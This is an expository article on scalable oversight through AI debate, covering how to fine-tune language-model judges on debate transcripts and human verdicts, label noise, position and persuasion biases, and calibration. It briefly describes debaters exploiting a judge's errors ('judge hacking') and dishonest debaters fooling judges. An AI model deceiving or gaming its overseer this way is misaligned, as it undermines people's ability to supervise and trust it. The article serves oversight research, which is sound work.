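# Training language model judges on debate transcripts and verdicts

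## What a debate judge does and why one would train it

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot easily answer alone. Two language models argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the arguments and decides which answer is correct. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, on the premise that refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly. If that holds, a judge who could not find the flaw in an answer alone may still recognise it once an opponent points it out. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

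Many experiments use an off-the-shelf language model as the judge, with instructions but no further training. Fewer fine-tune the judge on transcripts of earlier debates, each paired with the correct answer or a human judge's verdict.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gives an example of a debate about why a family in a short story is travelling through space together. Debater A answers that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a character who talks about building up a community and having lots of babies. Debater B answers that they are travelling for the money, and quotes the grandfather on the hundred million dollars his relatives are waiting to inherit. In the second round, A dismisses the grandfather's remark as a personal grievance, and B replies that A's quotation is about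 having children and has nothing to do with missions. The judge, who has never seen the story, must choose between the answers from these four speeches alone.

In consultancy, a single model, the consultant, argues without an opponent for an answer that experimenters assign to it, and that answer is wrong half the time. Researchers compare debate with consultancy because consultancy resembles a bad case of ordinary training from human feedback, in which a model argues for its own output and nobody argues back.

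The judge's verdict answers the question, and it can also serve as the reward that trains the debaters. Experimenters measure the judge's accuracy as the share of questions on which it picks the correct answer. For training, Arnesen and colleagues set the reward for each speech to the judge's expected confidence in that debater's side at the end of the debate. The advantage of this method is that nobody needs to know the correct answer. For the same reason, it risks rewarding a debater for exploiting the judge's errors (judge hacking) as well as for arguing better for the truth.

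Supplying a reward is harder than picking an answer. For picking an answer, 55% confidence in the right side is as good as 99%. But if a judge reports 99% after both a decent speech and an excellent one, the debater can't learn from the difference between them. Some errors also do more harm than others. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that endorsing a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

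Both judges and debaters can learn by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples of the desired output to make such outputs more likely. For a judge, an example is a transcript followed by the right verdict. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several outputs, each output gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In self-play, the two debaters are copies of the same model.

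Best-of-N is a substitute for training that takes less compute. It samples N speeches and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest, without changing any weights. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* describes using it to try out debate rules before committing to a reinforcement learning run. Researchers compare the resulting debaters using Elo ratings, a system from chess, computed from wins and losses. A debater with rating E₁ beats one with rating E₂ with probability 1/(1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)), so equal ratings mean an even contest and a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. Elo measures how often a debater persuades the judge, so a higher rating doesn't show that the debater leads the judge to the truth more often.

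### Two ways to make the judge weaker

An experiment on debate needs questions whose answers the researchers know, and a judge less able to answer them than the debaters. One way to create this gap is to hide information from the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the question, two candidate answers and the debaters' speeches, in which a software tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. Model judges scored 48% with no help, which is about chance, 54% with a consultant and 76% with a debate. A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%.

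The other way is to let the judge see everything and pick debaters that are more capable than it is. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using questions in mathematics, logic, science and other subjects. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges included three weaker models. Debate again beat consultancy, but results were mixed against the harder baseline of a judge answering the question alone. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after reading a debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better without the debate.

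When the story is hidden, a debate can help the judge merely by quoting passages it could not otherwise see. A judge that does well on QuALITY may therefore owe its score more to retrieval than to skill at weighing claims. The setting with a capability gap and no hidden text is closer to what people want debate for, because the judge has to learn from the arguments themselves.

### The case for training

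Off-the-shelf models agree too readily with whoever is talking to them. Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo, before any fine-tuning, sided with the consultant 72% of the time, even though the consultant was right only half the time. Its accuracy could be no higher than 78%, because even if it accepted every consultant who was right, it would also have to accept 44% of those who were wrong to reach 72% overall. Arnesen and colleagues also report that the judge Khan and colleagues used agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time, which by the same reasoning limits its accuracy to about 60%.

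An agreeable judge is less of a problem for debate than it seems, because in a debate the judge hears both sides and cannot agree with both. Arnesen and colleagues make this point too. They wanted a less agreeable judge partly to make the comparison fair, so that debate would not win merely because the judge agrees too readily in consultancy.

GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident as a debate judge when Arnesen and colleagues asked it to state a probability. One can instead use the probability that the model assigns to each debater's name as the next word of its verdict, but before fine-tuning those values clustered near 0 and 1. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports the same pattern when models judge pairs of answers without a debate. Where the model's next-word probabilities gave the first answer a 3% chance on average, that answer won 31% of the time. Asking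 the model to write an explicit estimate cut the average error from 0.27 to 0.12. Better prompting therefore fixes part of the problem, at least on that task, so one shouldn't credit training with gains that a reworded prompt could have achieved.

Many models gain nothing from reading a debate, and Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because the task is unfamiliar. Developers tune their models to answer questions, because users ask for that and most benchmarks measure it. Few models get any practice at weighing two opposing arguments. Putting six worked examples in the prompt brought no significant improvement, and asking the judge to reason step by step either made no difference or made things worse. Kenton and colleagues suggested a limited amount of fine-tuning on judging debates as the next thing to try, but did not test it.

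Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at how an untrained judge goes wrong. In their version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem and another, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it. They tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. In three, debate clearly improved the judge's ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, mostly because the judge stopped endorsing wrong ones. In the other two, debate had no effect. The judge in one of those two was gpt-oss-20B, a small open-weight model. A review of its correct verdicts found that it had checked the solution itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's objection without examining it.

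That sounds like a bad habit, and training might cure it by improving how the judge uses a transcript. But training can't add information to the transcript, and in both unsuccessful pairings the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Even a diligent judge would therefore have found little in the critique to learn from.

### People and untrained models compared

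The most recent evidence on untrained judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026). The team wrote 100 pairs of claims, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. In one pair, the true claim is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. The false claim is that the government funded exploratory research into supersonic airliners and dropped it as unviable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides over three rounds. One brought up Concorde, and the other replied that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Each judge chose a claim before reading the debate and again afterwards.

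The study had 507 human judges across five experiments. The main result comes from the 92 who judged a claim before and after reading one debate about it. Their accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%, as 19 people moved from the false claim to the true one and 4 moved the other way. Consultancy barely changed accuracy (51.25% before, 48.75% after) but made people much more confident. Debate therefore corrected people, but the debate group's final accuracy was not far above chance. Its initial accuracy was below chance partly because the researchers had balanced the sample so that about half held a false belief about the general subject.

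Model judges gave mixed results. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40% (p = .044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, which was not significant at the usual threshold (p = .068). Three other proprietary models showed no significant change, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In a separate condition, the researchers planted true or false beliefs through the judge's instructions, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro both improved significantly with debate. The unqualified "do not" in the title is therefore too strong.

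GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both finished more than 20 points above the human judges. Carro and colleagues think the models probably knew many of the facts from their original training, which left debate little to add. That is consistent with the 28 points model judges gained on QuALITY, where they could not have known the answer beforehand. None of the judges in the October study had been trained to judge debates, so its results are the baseline a trained judge would have to improve on.

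### The case for leaving the judge alone

Many researchers have considered the same weaknesses and still kept the judge untrained. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained debaters against a frozen judge, whose weights never change, and withheld the correct answers from training. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model's verdicts supply the reward.) Their reasoning is hard to fault on its own terms. If one has the correct answers, one can reward the debaters for matching them and doesn't need a judge. Debate is meant for questions without such labels, such as open-ended research or summaries of very long documents, so a method that needs labels to start seems to assume away the problem.

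Using an off-the-shelf judge is also simpler. If the judge stays fixed, any shift in its verdicts during training must come from the debaters, but if the judge is also learning, the shift could come from either. An off-the-shelf judge is also easy to swap for another. Arcadia Alignment repeated its experiments with several open-weight models as the judge, which would have been slower and more expensive if each one had needed fine-tuning.

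The objection about labels is weaker than it appears, because one could train the judge on questions with known answers and then use it on questions whose answers are unknown, in the hope that it has learned how to weigh arguments. The labels can also be human verdicts, which need not be correct. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their judge on verdicts that people had given after reading transcripts. Researchers at New York University and Anthropic already had a trained judge in their debate plans by 2023.

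This reply does require that the skill carry over to other debaters. A judge that has studied a few thousand transcripts may have learned to weigh evidence, or it may have learned how the debaters in those transcripts sound when they are wrong. A test set drawn from the same debaters would not distinguish the two. Any trained judge should therefore be tested for whether training makes it more accurate at all, and whether the improvement holds with unfamiliar debaters or with debaters who have practised winning that judge over.

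## Collecting transcripts and choosing the labels

The transcripts used to train a judge can come from people, from the models earlier researchers happened to use, or from the models the judge will eventually supervise.

### Whose debates

The best-known set of debates between people comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). Nineteen participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, argued and judged QuALITY questions between February and August 2023. They produced 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and GPT-4 argued in another 87 debates and 76 consultancies. The judge was always a person, who could question the debaters and decide when to stop.

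These judges reported a probability for each answer, and Michael and colleagues scored them by log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Under this formula, judges maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe. Compared with reporting 70%, a judge who believes an answer at 70% but reports 95% gains 0.44 points if the answer is right and loses 2.58 if it is wrong, which lowers the expected score. The reported probabilities should therefore be close to what the judges believed, which makes them usable as graded labels.

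Khan and colleagues supply most of the human verdicts on debates between models. Their annotators gave 6,476 verdicts, 953 of them in the final test phase, and spent over a thousand hours on the work.

Model debates are much cheaper to produce than human ones, but they can contain obvious signs that a speaker is lying. In Michael and colleagues' experiments, judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 acted as a dishonest consultant and 74% of the time when it acted as an honest one. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. A judge model trained only on the GPT-4 consultancies might learn to recognize clumsy lies but be little use against a debater that lies well.

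Collecting new debates from the models under supervision avoids this mismatch, at least until a newer model needs supervision. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) gives some reason to use the strongest debaters available, although it covers judges that grade answers without a debate. Judges trained on weaker models' answers did worse on stronger models' answers, while those trained on the stronger answers did only slightly worse on the older ones. If the questions have known answers to use as labels, new transcripts require only computing time, but using human verdicts as labels also requires people to read the transcripts.

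Several teams have released new human verdicts since 2025. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half the judges held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical. Each judge recorded an answer and a confidence level before and after the session, and wrote a justification. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people each read one debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. Carro and colleagues have also published their data.

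| Source | Who argues | Questions | Human verdicts, all protocols | Correct after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People; GPT-4 | QuALITY stories | 413 | 84% (people), 78% (GPT-4) |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | QuALITY stories | 6,476 | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 121 claims about COVID-19 | 896 | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 pairs of claims on 10 topics | 507 | 58% |
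| Liu and colleagues | Language models | 4 detective stories | 369 | 63% or 41%, depending on who spoke first |

The newer verdicts are less accurate, and they cover few distinct questions. Other collections have human labels of the wrong kind. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), for example, compares how models and people rate debate speeches. A model could learn to match the human ratings perfectly without learning which side is right.

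### The correct answer or the human verdict

Training a judge on the correct answers rewards it for using anything that predicts them, which includes not only good arguments but also its own knowledge and any habit that reveals which debater is dishonest. In Carro and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 could pick most of the true claims without any debate, so ground-truth labels there would mostly reward it for remembering facts.

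QuALITY is safer because the judge cannot see the story. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the human judge initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct. A model judge may know more at the start, though. The stories are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues warn that models may have been trained on them.

Answer keys also contain mistakes. Michael and colleagues asked debaters after their debates whether the official answer was correct. The debaters called it arguable 10% of the time and wrong or probably wrong another 3%, which limits judge accuracy to about 92.5%. A judge trained on the key therefore partly learns to guess what the question writer had in mind.

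Even when the answer key is correct, the transcript can favor the wrong answer. Judges got about two dozen of the human debates wrong, and in 46% of these the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. A careful reader of such a transcript might reasonably choose the wrong answer. This does no harm with enough data, because the model learns how often the weaker-looking side is right, and a calibrated probability should reflect that. But if the dataset is small, the model may learn to rely on an irrelevant clue that happens to match the key.

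Training on human verdicts teaches the judge to predict what a person would conclude, and it works even where no answer key exists. A verdict can also include a confidence level, while a correct-answer label only marks which answer is right. If the people have not read the story, learning to match their verdicts gives the model no reason to use its own memory of it.

A model trained on human judges' verdicts also learns their mistakes, including their overconfidence and underconfidence. Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident when they reported 90% or more, but in human debates they were underconfident below that. Rahman and colleagues' judges were overconfident overall, especially above 80%, while Khan and colleagues' debate judges were underconfident. A model trained on all three sets of verdicts would learn a mix of these tendencies.

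Filtering verdicts by confidence can clean the labels without an answer key. When Khan and colleagues dropped verdicts below 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy on static debates rose to 94%. Carro and colleagues raised accuracy from 61% to 75% by keeping only verdicts with at least 85% confidence, but that left little more than a quarter of the data. The discarded transcripts are presumably the close ones, on which a judge most needs practice. Collecting several verdicts per debate avoids this loss. Carro and colleagues reached 65% accuracy by weighting people's votes by confidence and combining them.

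### A worked example

Arnesen and colleagues chose human verdicts as labels. They trained one judge for both protocols on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from the Michael and Khan collections. Each label recorded which debater the human judge believed, with a confidence between 50% and 100%.

Arnesen and colleagues estimate that roughly 10% of the verdicts were wrong, which looks optimistic. Khan and colleagues' judges were wrong on 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, and at those rates about 17% of the verdicts in this mix of debates and consultancies would be wrong. Error rates were even higher in Michael and colleagues' human debates and consultancies. The 10% estimate could be right if the selected transcripts were easier than average.

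Some transcripts also don't match their labels. Khan and colleagues' consultancies ran for three rounds, and people gave a verdict only at the end. Arnesen and colleagues wanted to cover many questions without letting GPT-4's speeches dominate the dataset, so they used only the first speech from each of these consultancies and paired it with the final verdict. The label could therefore depend on quotations, or on answers to a judge's questions, that the model never saw in training.

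They defend this by arguing that later verdicts are more accurate and by citing earlier studies that found judges no more accurate after three rounds than after one. But equal average accuracy doesn't guarantee the same verdict on each transcript, and a label has to be right for its own transcript.

Elasky and colleagues checked this more directly by comparing verdicts on full debates with verdicts on the opening speeches alone. They tested three judges, and each gave the same verdict both times on 94–99% of questions. This is reassuring, but the judges were models reading debates. A person who has questioned a consultant for two more rounds may change their mind more often.

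### What random errors do

Suppose that each label simply names a side, and that it is wrong with probability ε regardless of what the transcript contains. Let p be the probability that side A is right, given the transcript. The label then names A with probability

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Supervised fine-tuning pushes the judge's probability for A towards q, the fraction of labels on such transcripts that name A. If 10% of labels are wrong, q = 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the probability the judge should give A. A probability that should be 95% becomes 86%, one that should be 60% becomes 58%, and 50% stays the same. The judge becomes less confident but still picks the same side.

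If the error rate ε is known, one can reverse the effect with p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). The correction may be unnecessary when the judge's confidence serves as a reward, because the better speech still scores higher, although at ε = 0.1 every difference in score between two speeches shrinks by a fifth.

Random errors also distort the test. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a judge that is right 80% of the time agrees with the labels when both are right (0.8 × 0.9 = 72%) and when both are wrong (0.2 × 0.1 = 2%), so its measured accuracy is 74%. A perfect judge would score only 90%. A model can therefore become more accurate than the people who labelled its data, and a test against their labels would still understate its accuracy. At an error rate of 17%, the judge that should assign a probability of 95% learns to assign 80%, and the judge that is 80% accurate scores about 70%.

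The main effect of wrong labels is that training needs more data. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the useful signal shrinks to 1 − 2ε of its size, and the judge needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many transcripts to learn the same thing. When the signal shrinks to 0.8, that multiplier is about 1.6, and it rises steeply as labels get worse. At the 57.6% accuracy of Carro and colleagues' judges, 1 − 2ε is 0.152 and the multiplier is about 43, so all 507 of their verdicts would be worth about a dozen clean labels.

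### Errors that people share

That arithmetic assumes that the errors have no pattern. Some human errors are probably close to random. Michael and colleagues found that in 38% of the debates people misjudged, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. Another reader might well have caught it. In 29%, the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition the judge held. Other readers are likely to have the same intuition, and a model can learn it from their verdicts.

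Liu and colleagues found that people identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. In a dataset with equal numbers of both, labels based on such verdicts would name the first speaker in 61% of debates. They would do so in 63% of the debates where the first speaker is right and 59% of those where the first speaker is wrong.

A judge that ignores the transcript and always picks the first speaker is right half the time, yet it agrees with 61% of the labels, while a perfect judge agrees with only 52%. Anyone who compared the two by their agreement with human verdicts would choose the one that ignores the transcript.

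The true effect of speaking order may be smaller than those figures suggest. Liu and colleagues used only four stories and kept the order fixed within each, so the two stories in which the honest side spoke first may just have been easier. Their evidence on presentation is better. They rewrote one side's speeches to be more persuasive without changing the facts of the story, and verdicts moved towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. They had first screened the rewritten debates for an effect on model judges, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. Still, a judge trained on such verdicts would learn to reward persuasive presentation.

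Annotators' prior beliefs also produce systematic errors. In 90 of the consultancies in Rahman and colleagues' study, the consultant argued for a wrong answer that the judge already favoured, and the judge's final verdict was wrong in 81% of these. After consultancy, accuracy fell from 63% to 56% among judges with mainstream views but rose from 59% to 64% among sceptics. A judge model trained on the transcripts without the annotators' beliefs would learn some average of the two groups, so recruiting different annotators would produce a different judge.

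Selecting annotators carefully only partly helps. Khan and colleagues cut their pool from 30 people to 21 based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts, choosing not to use the answer key. This filter removes careless annotators but can keep people who share a bias, since they also agree with each other. Replacing the people with a model does not make the errors random either. Elasky and colleagues found that, on logic puzzles, a solver's explanation helped model judges recognise correct solutions but also made them more likely to endorse wrong ones.

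The reliable way to find a shared error is to compare the judge's verdicts with correct answers. Even a team that trains entirely on human verdicts should therefore keep some questions with a trustworthy answer key for testing.

### Balancing and splitting the data

If debater A holds the correct answer in 60% of the training transcripts, a judge can be right 60% of the time by always choosing A. Each debater should therefore hold the correct answer in half of the transcripts, and the debater with the correct answer should appear in each position equally often. For the same reason, the consultant should argue for the correct answer in half of the consultancies.

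Arnesen and colleagues showed the debaters to the judge in random order. Khan and colleagues found strong position biases in their model judges, so they had the judges evaluate every debate twice, with the speakers swapped the second time. Carro and colleagues generated each debate in both orders.

A training set can likewise include each transcript in both orders, with the label still attached to the same answer. This is particularly useful with human verdicts. If people favour the first speaker, the labels on the swapped copies favour the second equally. Swapping doesn't correct the wrong labels, but it prevents the judge from learning the position bias behind them. The debaters must speak simultaneously, because in a sequential debate the swap would put a reply before the speech it answers.

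Swapping positions doesn't control for speech length. Word limits are the usual remedy. Khan and colleagues allowed debaters 150 words per speech and consultants 300, so that the judge had the same amount to read in both protocols.

Test questions should come from stories that are not in the training set. QuALITY asks several questions about each story, and a debate on one can reveal a good deal about the others. For example, a judge trained on the debate about why the family is travelling through space has already read about the grandfather's hundred million dollars, and could use that to answer a different question about the same story. Michael and colleagues guarded against the same leak with human judges by letting each participant judge only one question per story.

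Arnesen and colleagues therefore split their data by story. Some of the Michael debates used questions from the QuALITY validation set, which they wanted for testing. They removed every question whose story appeared in a training transcript and tested on the remaining 433. When accuracy is near 75%, a single pass over 433 questions has a margin of error of about four points either way, so it could easily miss a small improvement.

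The right unit for splitting data into training and test sets depends on the dataset. For Rahman and colleagues' data, the unit is at least the claim, because several people judged each one. For Carro and colleagues' data, it is the topic, because their debaters had to argue from a consistent general position, such as that supersonic airliners had once been in service. A judge that learns this position from one debate can use it on the topic's nine other pairs of claims. Liu and colleagues' 68 debates are versions of four originals and reuse their opening speeches. Splitting them by debate would put near-copies in both sets, and splitting by story would leave at most three stories to train on.

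## Supervised fine-tuning of a judge

Supervised fine-tuning trains a judge by next-word prediction. The model reads a transcript and predicts the name of the debater the label favours.

### One training step

Each training example starts with a prompt that contains the rules of the debate, the question, the two answers and the speeches. Arnesen and colleagues also told their judge that one answer was correct and that tags in the speeches showed which quotations were genuine. They asked the judge to give a debater's name and a confidence in a fixed format, such as "Debater_A | 91%", and varied the prompt's wording during training so that the judge would not depend on one phrasing.

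The model gives a score, called a logit, to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum turns them into probabilities. If we consider only the two names, with logits z_A and z_B, the probability for debater A is

p = e^(z_A) / (e^(z_A) + e^(z_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_A − z_B))).

Suppose the judge reads the debate about the travelling family and gives A a logit of 1.2 and B a logit of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so p is 69%. The cross-entropy loss is −ln of the probability the judge gave to the target. If A is right, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If B is right, it is −ln 0.31 = 1.17.

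Training then adjusts the model to lower the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to z_A is p − y, where y is 1 if A is right and 0 if B is right, and the gradient with respect to z_B is y − p. If A is right, the gradient for z_A is −0.31, so training raises A's logit and lowers B's. Subtracting 0.5 times each gradient from its logit would raise A's probability from 69% to 75%. If B is right, the gradient for z_A is 0.69, and the same step would lower A's probability to 53%. Training therefore changes the judge most when it was confident and wrong, and very little when it was confident and right.

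A training step on one transcript changes the model's weights, so it also shifts the judge's verdicts on other transcripts that the model represents similarly. The judge can therefore learn something general from a few hundred examples, but it can also pick up an irrelevant clue that several of them share.

The same gradient explains why this loss tends to produce calibrated probabilities. Suppose debater A is right in 60% of the transcripts that the model can't distinguish from this one. At p = 0.69, the average gradient is 0.69 − 0.60 = 0.09, so training lowers A's probability until it reaches 0.60. Calibration fails if training continues until the model has memorised individual labels, because the model then distinguishes every transcript from the others.

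### Reading the verdict

At test time the more probable name is enough, but a useful reward needs the probability itself. The usual formula divides the total probability of all tokens that express one verdict by the total for both verdicts. It appears in *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studies models that check reasoning without a debate. If the names are "Debater_A" and "Debater_B", one has to read the probability at the final letter, where the names differ. Some commercial interfaces show only the 20 most probable tokens, so the less likely name can be missing.

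The judge should also read each debate in both speaker orders. If it gives A 69% when A appears first and 55% when A appears second, the average is 62%. If the judge's preference for the first speaker adds a constant amount to the logit difference, the average always favors the debater the judge would favor without that preference, even if one order alone would have reversed the verdict. George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller (2024), in *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, ran every test debate in both orders and averaged the results.

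An alternative is to sample several verdicts and count them. In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues sampled their untrained judge eight times and used the share of votes as the reward, so six votes gave 0.75. This works even when token probabilities are unavailable, but it is noisy. If the true probability is 69%, the share from eight votes has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Reading the probabilities of the name tokens gives the exact figure in one pass.

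### The GPT-4-Turbo judge

In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo with human verdicts as labels to get usable probabilities for the reward and a judge that agreed less readily with consultants. The base model is long out of date, but their account still shows what this kind of training can fix.

On validation data, the fine-tuned judge was more accurate and better calibrated than the original in both debate and consultancy. For an earlier version of the judge, used for debates with one speech per side, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 69% to 74% and lowered the Brier score from 0.29 to 0.17. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and a judge that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

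The untrained judge's probabilities were therefore worse than useless, although it picked the right side 69% of the time. A judge with that accuracy that always reported complete certainty would score 0.31, close to the untrained judge's score. After training, accuracy was 74%, and a judge that reported 74% confidence on every debate would have scored 0.19. The trained judge did slightly better, at 0.17, so it had some ability to tell clear debates from close ones. Most of the improvement was in calibration, and accuracy rose by a more modest five points.

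Arnesen and colleagues describe the final judge's calibration as near-ideal. Random errors in the human labels should have made the judge somewhat underconfident about the correct answers, so either those errors were rarer than the human error rates suggest or something else offset their effect.

### One judge for debate and consultancy

Arnesen and colleagues used the same judge in both debate and consultancy for consistency. With a different judge for each protocol, a difference in accuracy could come from the judges rather than the protocols.

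Training on consultancies also teaches the judge how often to believe a lone advocate. Debates can't teach this, because every debate has an advocate on each side. Suppose the judge gives consultants a 72% chance of being right on average, while the labels support them half the time. The average gradient is then 0.22, and training pushes the judge to believe consultants less. The consultancy prompt also helps, because it states that the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time and that disbelieving the consultant is "not an insult".

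The correction went too far. The fine-tuned judge sided with the first consultant it faced only 36% of the time, which limits its accuracy to 86%. This consultant was a small Llama model that had only learned to imitate earlier transcripts. Arnesen and colleagues suspect that the judge agreed so rarely because its training transcripts came from people and GPT-4-Turbo, and the Llama model was either weaker or unfamiliar. After they trained the consultant against the judge, the judge agreed with it about half the time.

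So the judge had learned which kinds of speech people believed, rather than a fixed rule of believing half of all consultants. Its rate of belief therefore depended on who was speaking. This is probably desirable in a judge, but a 50% agreement rate on the training data doesn't guarantee 50% on a new consultant.

Arnesen and colleagues do not report results for a judge trained on debates alone, so it is unclear whether also training on consultancies made the judge better at judging debates, made it worse, or had no effect.

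### Written confidences and token probabilities

Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge to write the name of the debater it chose, followed by a confidence, but they got the best-calibrated results by using the probability the judge assigned to the name instead. Fine-tuning had made these probabilities less concentrated near 0 and 1.

The loss may explain this. On the name token, it penalizes the judge for being wrong, and the penalty grows with the judge's confidence. On the stated confidence, it only penalizes writing a different number from the human judge's. If a person wrote "91%" and picked the wrong side, the training target is still "91%". The loss also treats "90%" as just as wrong as "12%", because both are different tokens from the target. Training therefore fits the written number to people's reporting habits, and the name probability to how often people pick each side on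 such transcripts.

The ranking can be reversed for untrained judges, as in the pairwise comparisons in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) found that token probabilities rise above 0.999 when the judge has to answer in a structured format. Three Qwen3.5 models were more confident in their wrong verdicts than in their right ones. *VERDI* covers judges that verify claims without a debate, but the problem could easily arise in debate too.

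*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can be well calibrated on one of the two measures and badly calibrated on the other. For a debate judge, the sensible default is to check both measures before fine-tuning on verdicts and to read the name tokens afterward.

Better training might make written confidences more accurate. *ConfTuner* (2025) describes a loss that weights the probability the model gives to each possible written confidence by the squared distance between that confidence and the outcome. If the model is right in two thirds of similar cases, the loss is lowest when it writes 67%. Imitation does not reward accuracy in this way. None of the debate studies has tried this loss, so the advantage of name tokens in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment may be due more to how they trained the written confidence than to a general weakness of written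 confidences.

Rescaling the untrained judge's logits can also improve calibration, and it takes much less compute than fine-tuning. Verdicts with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 look almost identical, but the logits for the two sides differ by 6.9 in the first and 9.2 in the second. Dividing these differences by 8 gives probabilities of 70% and 76%. One can choose the divisor using a few hundred labelled debates, without changing the model's weights. Rescaling can't make the judge pick the right side more often, and it would not help much where the judge is more confident when wrong. But most of the improvement in the earlier GPT-4-Turbo judge was in calibration, so rescaling would have been a useful baseline, and Arnesen and colleagues don't report testing it.

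### Weak judges as teachers

A trained judge can also produce labels for training a stronger model. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) tested this with Qwen-7B as the weak model and Qwen-14B as the strong one. "Weak-to-strong generalization" means training a strong model on a weaker model's labels in the hope that it will outperform the weaker model. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) had already proposed using a weak model to judge debates and label data on science questions.

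Lang and colleagues paired each question with a candidate answer, which was right half the time. Two copies of Qwen-14B debated for three turns whether the answer was correct. In one debate, the question was what people use to lift scrap iron, and the candidate answer was electromagnets. The second debater objected that electromagnets can hold magnetic materials but aren't strong enough to lift them. The first replied, in effect, that electromagnets are strong enough.

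Lang and colleagues then fine-tuned the weak model on the questions and transcripts, with the correct answers as labels. They added a classification head, a small layer with two outputs for "correct" and "incorrect", instead of using name tokens. The outputs serve the same purpose as the two name logits, without the need to search the vocabulary for tokens that express a verdict. The disadvantage is that the new layer has to be trained from scratch, whereas a language model has already learned something about what a debater's name means as an answer to who won.

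They trained four such judges, each on a different set of debates about the same questions, and averaged their predictions on new questions. They then used these averages as labels to train a strong model, the student. They sampled up to 20,000 examples from each dataset, using half to train the weak judges and half for the student. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Weak model, no debate | Student, no debate | Student, one judge | Student, four judges with separate debates | Strong model trained on correct answers |
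|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.7 | 92.6 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA (commonsense reading) | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| AnthropicHH (chatbot answers) | 48.8 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 |

Lang and colleagues emphasise the performance gap recovered, which is the student's gain over the weak model divided by the gain from training on correct answers. On SciQ this is (92.6 − 90.0)/(93.4 − 90.0) = 76%, compared with 44% without debate. These percentages look large partly because the gaps are small. On AnthropicHH the method recovers 70% of the gap, but that gap is only two points and every model performs at about chance. In absolute terms, the full method beat ordinary weak supervision by 0.6 to 1.1 points.

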